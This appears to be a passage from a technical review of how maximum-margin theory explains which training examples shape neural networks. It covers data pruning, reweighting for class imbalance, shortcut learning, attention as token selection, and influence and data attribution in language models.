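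Most of the scores that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet still beat random selection, but few matched training on the full data, even when they kept 80% of it. Selecting examples by score also made class imbalances worse, which hurt accuracy until the experimenters corrected for it. But a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well with a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it. The number of examples a network needs therefore depends on what it has already learned, as well as on the geometry of the new data.

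### Mislabelled and atypical examples

Mislabelled examples are the clearest candidates for support vectors. The rest of the data usually contradict a wrong label, so a linear classifier trained without the mislabelled point would predict a different label for it. Removing a point can change its predicted label only if the point is a support vector. When Toneva et al. changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the mislabelled images were among the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable. Feldman and Zhang also found that the images with the highest memorisation scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

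These examples strongly affect how the network classifies them, but they often do not help it classify new data. Paul and colleagues trained on 40% of CIFAR-10 and varied which range of scores they kept. The best range left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when 10% of the labels were random. In the forgetting experiments, removing the most forgotten images reduced accuracy less than removing those ranked just below them. Boser and colleagues saw a similar effect with ambiguous digits in 1992. Margin theory predicts that such points shape the boundary, but not whether they improve it.

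Rare but correctly labelled examples can get the same scores as mislabelled ones. The only image of an unusual kind of bee may be as hard to predict from the rest of the data as a beetle labelled as a bee. Feldman and Zhang argue that a learning algorithm cannot reliably tell the two apart, so it has to memorise both to benefit from the rare one. A filter that removes all the hardest examples would therefore remove useful ones along with the errors.

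Findings conflict on whether low-margin examples and memorised examples are largely the same. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between memorisation and their difficulty scores on CIFAR-100, but Sorscher and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.7 on ImageNet. The two studies used different networks and data, and neither paper explains why the results differ. The two groups of examples can differ even in a linear classifier. In the three-point example, x₁ is a support vector, but the classifier gets it right without having trained on it, so it isn't memorised.

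The choice of features can also hide the difference between memorised and ordinary examples. Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. Then 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed the unusual images near others of their class, so the last layer could classify them even when they were left out of its training subset. A count of support vectors on frozen features would therefore miss most of the examples the network had to memorise.

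## Does reweighting training examples change the result?

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts in the loss. Practitioners often give rare classes a larger loss weight to make up for their small numbers. Margin theory predicts that loss weights do not affect the direction that a linear classifier approaches during training, as long as they are all positive.

### Why the loss weights drop out

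If a point has margin q and loss weight c, its weighted exponential loss is

c e^(−q) = e^(−(q − log c)).

The loss weight therefore acts like subtracting a constant, log c, from the margin. The margins grow without bound, so the constant becomes negligible in comparison. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain the result differently, by observing that a loss weight of 3 is the same as three copies of the point, and copies add no new constraint to the hard-margin problem.

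The shift disappears slowly because a loss weight of 256 changes a support vector's margin by 5.5, while a million steps of training raise it by only about 14. In the three-point example, if x₁ has a loss weight of 100 and gradient flow starts from the origin, the separator is about 20 degrees from the maximum-margin direction at t = 10³, 14 degrees at t = 10⁶ and 8 degrees at t = 10¹². Without the extra loss weight, it would point in that direction throughout.

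*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that the error in the direction shrinks at least as fast as 1/log t for any bounded loss weights. The bound is smaller when the loss weights cₙ are close to the multipliers αₙ of the margin problem. The formula for the residual explains this, since it gives each support vector a margin of about log t + log(ηcₙ/αₙ), which is the same for all of them when the loss weights are proportional to the multipliers.

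Loss weights do have a lasting effect on data that no hyperplane separates. In the earlier example with two copies of (0, 1), one of (0, −1) and one of (1, 1), the model's second weight converges to log 2. Doubling the loss weight of (0, −1) balances the conflicting points, so the model's second weight converges to zero instead.

The prediction is weaker for nonlinear networks because loss weights can affect which KKT point training reaches, even though the KKT conditions don't contain them. In the two-neuron network with p = (1, 0.25), q = (−1, 0.25) and r = (0, 10), the distant point r turned both neurons upward early in training. If r has a loss weight of 0.001, its early pull is too weak to do this, so each neuron stays on its own point and training reaches the global optimum instead of the suboptimal limit. Xu and colleagues prove that loss weights leave a network's largest normalised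 margin unchanged, but only for minimisers of a penalised loss as the penalty shrinks to zero, not for plain gradient descent.

### The effect fades in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested the prediction in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class and class loss weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

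The networks also came to label individual images similarly. For the average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks with the same loss weights but different random starts. The 82% comes from comparing majority votes over nine networks, which removes some of the random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Several changes to training affected the result:

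- L2 regularisation preserved some of the effect. At a fixed penalty, each point's coefficient in the weighted sum for the parameters is proportional to its loss weight, so this is what the theory predicts.
- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not preserve it. Dropout does not stop the parameters from growing.
- A ResNet with batch normalisation still showed an effect after 1,000 epochs, but the same network without normalisation did not. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this. The normalised networks still had large last-layer weights, so a limit on the size of the outputs is not an obvious explanation.
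- Removing images of one class had a lasting effect, and loss weights did not correct for it.

The effect of reweighting took far longer to fade than most training runs last. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme loss weights.

The effect of reweighting can also fade without margin maximisation. With the squared loss, any model that fits every label exactly has zero loss whatever the loss weights are. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses a simplified network with this loss and finds that reweighting helps rare classes early in training but makes no difference at the end. Byrd and Lipton's results are consistent with margin theory, but also with other accounts of networks that fit all their training data.

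### Losses that keep the effect

Changing the tail of the loss gives a sharper test. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and a loss that decays like u^(−a), gradient descent converges to the unit vector w that minimises

Σ cₙ/(w·xₙ)^a

among those that separate the data. Here the loss weights cₙ stay in the limit. For the points (1, 0) and (0, 2) with a = 1, the ratio of the first weight to the second is the cube root of 2c₁/c₂. Multiplying c₁ by 8 therefore doubles the ratio permanently.

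The cube root also suggests why ordinary loss weights can be too small. Wang and colleagues consider two high-dimensional clusters, one with τ times as many training points as the other. If the cluster centres are far enough apart, training with the 1/u loss and a weight of about τ³ on the rare class gives an error on balanced test data that goes to zero as the problem grows. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

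They then trained networks on images of cats and dogs at a ratio of 10:1, and on celebrity photos from the CelebA data set, and continued training after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. Loss weights had little effect with cross-entropy but raised test accuracy with the polynomial loss. Both kinds of network fitted all their training data, so fitting alone cannot explain why the weights' effect disappears under cross-entropy. This comparison is better evidence for the margin account than the fading of that effect alone. When they stopped training early, loss weights helped with both losses.

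One can also change the margin that each class must reach. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study the loss

c log(1 + e^(b − Δq)),

where c, b and Δ depend on the class. At large margins this is close to c e^b e^(−Δq). The additive term b thus only multiplies the loss by a constant, like a loss weight, and drops out of the limit. The factor Δ changes how fast the loss decays, so it stays. In the limit, a linear classifier solves a hard-margin problem in which each class needs a margin of at least 1/Δ. Halving Δ for the rare class doubles the margin it needs.

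At the start of training, however, a smaller Δ weakens the rare class's gradient. Kini and colleagues therefore combine it with an additive term that strengthens the gradient early on. They tested the losses on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. In the "long-tailed" version, class sizes fell gradually, and in the "step" version half the classes were small. The table gives accuracy on balanced data:

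| Loss | Long-tailed | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Cross-entropy with loss weights | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Additive term only | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Factor Δ only | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Both | 80.8% | 79.1% |

They tuned the last three losses on the same images they used to measure accuracy. The additive term alone beat the factor Δ alone, although only Δ affects the limit. So analyzing the limit can be a poor way to predict what helps in an ordinary training run.

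### Shortcuts and rare groups

A maximum-margin classifier can rely on a feature that is usually right and memorise the exceptions, even if another feature is always right. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. After multiplication by the label, every image has these coordinates:

- The bird's shape, which is always 0.1.
- The background, which is 1 if it matches the bird and −1 if it does not.
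- One private coordinate for each training image, which is 1 for that image and 0 for all others. It stands for details by which a large model can recognise the image.

There are 990 images with a matching background and 10 without. A separator that ignores the background needs a squared norm of at least 90.9, because the shape is a weak signal and most of the norm goes on amplifying it. One that ignores the shape needs only 40.6, because it uses the background for the 990 and memorises the 10. The maximum-margin solution combines the two and has a squared norm of 28.9:

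| Training images | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Multiplier, matching / not | Margin on new images, matching / not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 matching, 10 not | 2.89 | 0.70 | 0.015 / 1.41 | 0.99 / −0.41 |
| 10 matching, 10 not | 1.67 | 0 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

In the first row, the classifier gets every training image right and every new exception wrong. All 1,000 images are support vectors, but the 10 exceptions have almost half of the total multiplier. Positive loss weights would not change this row. Deleting 980 of the matching images solves the problem, because the remaining images are easy to memorise and the background no longer helps overall.

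Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, prove a similar result for a core feature that is noisy rather than small. In their setting, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of new examples in the worst group. They also trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. Even with loss weights that balanced the groups, the worst group's test error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to more than 60% for wide networks that fitted all the training data. Training a wide network on a group-balanced subset, 3.4% of the data, reduced that error to 15.1%.

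Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that a linear classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature predicts every label. On MNIST digits, they found that the norm needed to separate the data grows with the number of training points. A classifier can therefore have a smaller norm if it uses the shortcut for most points and fits only the exceptions with the other features. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) also traces reliance on shortcuts to the maximum-margin bias.

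Nagarajan and colleagues identify another cause, a form of reweighting. Suppose the only folded inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the second coordinate is the shortcut, and 90% of the examples are copies of the first. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut. But under gradient flow, the weight on the shortcut converges to ½ log 9, about 1.1, while the other weight grows only like log t. To test this in networks, they copied majority examples until the majority outnumbered the minority by 10 to 1. The copies don't change the margin problem, but they made networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rely more on the shortcut.

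### Removing some shortcuts but not others

Another remedy is to edit the training images so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label, for example by replacing backgrounds at random. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses the margin limit to work out what happens if the edits cover only some of the shortcuts. In the model, the core feature has size a, shortcut j has size bⱼ, and all of these features always agree with the label in the original training data. With enough varied edits, the maximum-margin solution puts zero weight on the covered shortcuts, weight proportional to a on the core feature, and weight proportional to bⱼ on each uncovered shortcut. It classifies an image correctly if a² plus the sum of bⱼ² over the uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label exceeds the sum over those that disagree.

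Suppose a² is 2, and bⱼ² is 3 for both the background and a watermark. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, and the classifier is right. Once edits cover the background, its term drops out, so the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier gets the same image wrong. The worst case, in which both are misleading, still improves from −4 to −1.

An automatic editor may also change the bird by mistake and keep the old label. In the model, one such image can make the classifier ignore the core feature. Suppose this bad edit has folded coordinates (−a, −z, b) and a good edit has (a, z, b), where a is the core feature, z the covered shortcuts and b the uncovered ones. Their average is (0, 0, b), and the smallest weights that give this average a margin of 1 use only the uncovered shortcuts. Those weights also give every training image a margin of 1, so they are the maximum-margin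 solution for the whole training set. In a simulation with 1,000 points, one bad edit reduced the worst group's accuracy to zero after 873 steps. A single genuine image with a misleading uncovered shortcut would restore some weight on the core feature.

Deep networks only partly followed this model. On bird photos with both shortcuts, covering the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5% and raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Both changes were in the predicted direction. However, the same additive rule holds for logistic regression on noisy data, where the optimum is finite, so these changes are not specific evidence for margin maximisation. The more distinctive prediction, collapse after one bad edit, held less clearly in deep networks. In networks trained on cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, accuracy fell gradually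 as the share of bad edits rose.

### Reweighting in current practice

Recent work still reports gains from rebalancing. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) raised worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds data set from 57.3% to 80.8% by sampling suspected minority images more often, though in only one run. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) learns a loss weight for each example, giving large weights to images that contradict the shortcut, and reports strong worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. These gains are consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the limit of long training.

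Training speed is one reason for such gains. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. The network began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183 without loss weights, but had improved on all four digits by step 70 when the loss was weighted.

Many practitioners now retrain only the last layer of a large network, often on data that this layer cannot separate. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that loss weights do affect the final classifier in this setting. For Gaussian features and the squared loss, the best loss weight is larger than the usual choice, which is the ratio of the class sizes. When 20% of the examples are in the rare class, that ratio is 4, but with five examples per feature, it takes a loss weight of 7 to equalise the two classes' errors. With the same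 class sizes and fewer than 2.5 examples per feature, no loss weight equalises them. In tests on CelebA, the best loss weight also rose as the number of examples per feature fell.

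## Does the picture apply to language models?

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is a stretch of text, called the context, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Pretraining, the first phase of training, uses general text and minimises the same cross-entropy loss as image classification, but it violates most of the assumptions behind the margin theorems.

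### Where pretraining breaks the assumptions

Different tokens can follow the same context. For example, "doctor", "lawyer" and "reviewer" all make sense after "She is excellent at her role as a" (Thrampoulidis, 2024, *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*). No model can give each of them a probability of 1, so the loss can't fall below the entropy of the next token given the context, which is greater than zero. A single training token with a predicted probability of one half or less keeps the total loss from falling below log 2, the threshold in Lyu and Li's theorem.

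Long contexts seldom repeat exactly, so a large enough model could in principle memorise what followed each one and lower the loss much further. Pretraining rarely lasts long enough for that, let alone long enough to reach the late phase that the margin theorems describe. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that a few passes over the same text lower the loss nearly as well as the same amount of new text, but that the benefit of further passes drops sharply.

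Developers usually train language models with AdamW or Muon and add weight decay, which the margin results for Adam and Muon don't cover. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that AdamW's limit points are KKT points of a different problem, minimizing the loss subject to a bound on the largest absolute weight. This bound keeps the weights finite, so no training token's influence ever vanishes completely. The theorems for nearly homogeneous networks also don't cover standard transformers, because these use normalisation layers and softmax attention.

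Thrampoulidis notes that researchers have observed growing weights in transformer language models. This fits the theory, but growth alone doesn't show which direction the weights take.

### What replaces separability

Thrampoulidis analyses a model simple enough to solve. A fixed vector h represents each context, and gradient descent trains only the last layer, which has one weight vector per token. A token's score is the inner product of its weight vector with h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To reach the loss floor, these probabilities must match the frequencies in the training data, which imposes two conditions:

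- For two tokens that both follow a context in the data, the difference in scores must equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. Finite weights can achieve this.
- A token that never follows the context must have a probability of zero. Its score must therefore fall infinitely far below the others.

Thrampoulidis proves that, if the data allow both conditions, gradient descent with a small constant step size splits the weights into two parts. The part that sets the score differences between observed tokens converges to a finite solution of the first condition. The rest grows without bound, and its direction converges to that of a maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest weights that give equal scores to all tokens observed after a context and a score at least 1 lower to every other token. Ji and Telgarsky found a similar split for binary data with conflicting labels.

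Suppose a single context, represented by h = 1, occurs four times. Token A follows it three times, B once and C never. The weights are then just the three scores. In the finite part, the score of A exceeds that of B by log 3, or about 1.10. The diverging part has the direction (1, 1, −2), with A and B tied and C below them. Under gradient flow on the average loss, starting from zero, the scores develop as follows:

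| Time t | Score of A minus score of B | Average score of A and B minus score of C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 6.5 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | 13.4 | 0.0000007 |
| 10¹² | 1.10 | 27.2 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The average loss approaches its floor of 0.56, and the probabilities of A and B approach 75% and 25%.

Deleting one of the three occurrences of A lowers A's probability to 67% but leaves the diverging direction unchanged. If the only occurrence of B is deleted, B never follows the context, so its probability goes to zero and the diverging direction turns by 60 degrees. The single occurrence of B therefore acts somewhat like a support vector. But the occurrences of A also matter because they set the probabilities, so the diverging direction alone does not determine the model's predictions.

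For a new context, if the diverging part gives two tokens different scores, it eventually determines which one the model ranks higher. This part depends only on which tokens follow each training context, not on how often they do, so in the limit a typo that occurs once counts as much as a common word.

Thrampoulidis shows that both conditions can be met if the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Real training text has far more distinct contexts than a language model's last layer has dimensions. This requirement is sufficient but not necessary, and one of his illustrations has three contexts in two dimensions. He suggests that nonlinear layers could supply the missing capacity, but the theorem about gradient descent covers only the linear model with fixed context vectors.

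### Longer sequences can drop out

Some sequence models apply the same weights once per token, so a longer input passes through them more often. Suppose a model with one weight w multiplies its input by w at every step. Two training examples have the input 1 and the label +1, but one takes one step and the other takes three. Their margins are w and w³. Under the exponential loss, their gradients with respect to w have magnitudes e^(−w) and 3w²e^(−w³). At w = 3, the longer example's gradient is about a billion times smaller than the shorter one's.

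*Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) generalises this to linear state-space models, which update a hidden state with the same matrix at every token, and linear autoregressive models, which feed their own outputs back in as inputs. For both, the limiting direction is that of a KKT point of a margin problem in which only the examples with the slowest-growing margins must reach a margin of 1. The other examples only restrict which weights are allowed. Growth is measured along the path that training takes, so a margin of w₁ + (w₂ − w₃)², although quadratic, grows only linearly if w₂ and w₃ stay equal.

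If extra steps make margins grow faster, short examples determine the limit. The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, the weights converge in direction, and each margin grows like a whole-number power of the weight norm. It also concerns a yes-or-no label on the final output, not prediction of every next token. It is therefore a conjecture that language models favour short documents for this reason.

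### Support vectors among the tokens

Attention combines information from different tokens in a transformer. It gives each token a score, turns the scores into positive weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the token vectors. In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) study one attention layer followed by a fixed linear output layer. Each token then has a fixed value, which is the margin the model would have if all the attention went to that token. The loss is lowest when the token with the highest value gets all the attention. A softmax can only approach this, so the attention layer's parameters must keep growing.

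The resulting margin problem is to find the smallest attention weights that score each selected token at least 1 above every other token in its sequence. Suppose a token x has the score a·x, where a is the trainable vector. The selected token is (2, 1) and the others are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Subtracting these from the selected token gives (1, 0) and (2, 1), the points p and q in the first linear example that uses those names. The solution is again a = (1, 0), and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The token (1, 1) lies on the margin and (0, 0) lies beyond it, so (1, 1) is the support vector. Support vectors here are tokens that compete with the selected one, not training documents.

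*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) first made this connection. It proves convergence to the best separator for a single sequence in which all the discarded tokens have the same value. The softmax provides the exponential tail that margin maximisation needs, so Tarzanagh and colleagues can allow losses without one, even −u, where u is the margin of the model's output. The training loss does not need to go to zero either.

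The proofs cover less when there are many sequences. Tarzanagh and colleagues write the scores as x·Wz, where z is a query vector and W is the trained matrix. They prove that the direction of the lowest-loss matrix within a given norm approaches the best separator as the allowed norm grows. If W is a single matrix, the norm in the margin problem is the L2 norm of its entries. If W is a product of two matrices, as in real transformers, the norm is the sum of W's singular values, which favours low-rank solutions.

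Gradient descent on W may instead converge to a solution that selects the wrong tokens. It converges to a locally optimal separator if it starts with large enough weights and close enough to that separator's direction. The tokens selected by such a separator need only have higher values than the tokens on the margin, so tokens with even higher values can lie beyond the margin. The guarantee of reaching the best separator requires the first gradient step to separate the right tokens and all later steps to keep them separated.

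In experiments with five sequences of five random tokens, the share of runs that reached the best separator approached 100% as the dimension grew. Tarzanagh and colleagues conjecture that enough dimensions remove the wrong solutions. But higher dimensions also made nearly all the tokens lie close to the margin more often. Gradient descent therefore finds the separator most reliably in a setting where few tokens are irrelevant to it.

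With a nonlinear output layer, the best output may mix several tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues conjecture that one part of the weights then grows without bound and selects the tokens, while another part stays finite and sets their proportions. Thrampoulidis notes that his theorem for next-token prediction has the same form.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions:

- *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) also trains the token vectors. If the attention vector then converges in direction under gradient flow, it reaches the maximum-margin selection of the important tokens. The proof assumes that each sequence has exactly one token that indicates its label and that the rest are irrelevant.
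- *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) uses linear attention, which makes the output linear in the trained weights. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues then applies directly, but each training point is a whole task, consisting of several labelled examples and a question.
- Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, study a task in which the model must find an earlier token that correlates with the last one and output the token after it. They train a minimal attention model with the squared loss, which often has a minimum at finite weights. For data that meet a condition with high probability, they rule out such minima. If the loss goes to zero and some further conditions hold, the weights grow logarithmically towards a maximum-margin separator.
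- *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds that training scores and values together concentrates attention on few tokens, even when more evenly spread attention could give the same predictions.

These results explain why attention may become sharply focused, but they do not identify which documents determine what a language model learns, because a document's tokens can lie on the margin in one attention layer and far beyond it in another.

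### How concentrated is influence in pretrained models?

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made influence functions efficient enough to use on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They estimated how much one more copy of a training sequence would change the log-probability of a given output. An influence of 1 means the extra copy would multiply the output's probability by e, or about 2.7.

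For the eight plotted outputs, no sequence had an influence above 1, and few exceeded 0.1. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. Influence was therefore highly concentrated, but the other 99% of sequences still accounted for roughly half or more of the positive total. The largest influences followed a power law, decreasing smoothly without a cutoff that would separate support vectors from the rest.

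When the model completed a famous passage, the most influential training sequences contained that passage. The highest influence was 0.45 for the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The second value may be so low because the model had seen the sentence so often that another copy would hardly matter, much as near-duplicates reduce each other's influence in a linear classifier.

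These figures are crude. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data, counted only some of the model's layers and ignored negative influence when they calculated the shares. Like other influence functions, their method can miss effects from early in training, and Wang and colleagues note that its estimates agree only modestly with the results of retraining.

Retraining gives more direct evidence. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues looked for the sources of toxic output in a 160-million-parameter language model. Retraining without the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

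Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens and penalised about 2% of them during pretraining, which cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. The effect may therefore be much more concentrated among tokens than among documents. However, penalising a token trains the model against it, which is a stronger intervention than deleting it, so the result does not measure leave-one-out influence.

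Matlin and colleagues add that examples that have strongly influenced a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A model that has learned a skill may no longer need the data it learned the skill from, and other data become useful only after it has that skill.

### Fine-tuning on small data sets

The theory's conditions come closest to holding in fine-tuning, when developers train a pretrained model further on a small data set. Long example answers rarely conflict because few share an exact context, and training can pass over them many times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that, in fine-tuning on worked solutions with long reasoning, repeating a smaller set improved performance on other tasks more than using a larger set with fewer repetitions. The gains levelled off once the model predicted nearly every token of the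 training solutions correctly.

Even if the model predicted every training token correctly, its total loss could be far above Lyu and Li's threshold. A million tokens, each predicted with a probability of 99.9%, have a total loss of about 1,000. The gains also levelled off around when the late phase of margin growth would begin, so they are not evidence that a larger margin helps.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. For a token with predicted probability p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 1 − p times the gradient of −log(p/(1 − p)), the negative log-odds. At p = 0.999, this factor makes the token's gradient a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. With two classes, the log-odds are the margin, so this is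 the same shrinking of the gradient that makes well-classified points drop out of the maximum-margin solution.

Yet the confidently predicted tokens were often the ones that stated the fact. In one test with 50 facts and 50 documents per fact, Yu and colleagues ranked documents by how well their gradients matched the gradient for a question about the fact. Recall is the share of the 50 correct documents that appear among the top 50:

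| Gradient used | All tokens | Top ten tokens per document |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1% | 30% |
| Negative log-odds | 35% | 100% |

On a separate benchmark that checks the rankings by retraining models, using log-odds gradients improved the results of all three methods tested, by a factor of up to 4.9. So a training token's small loss gradient at the end of fine-tuning is poor evidence that the model did not learn from it.

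The sources were harder to find when more documents stated the same fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK, a standard method, and from 70% to 45% for the method used by Grosse and colleagues. A simple search for matching words did well throughout, because each fact had distinctive names. The experiment measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact. It doesn't measure whether deleting one of them would change the model's answer, which it might not if 49 others state the same fact.
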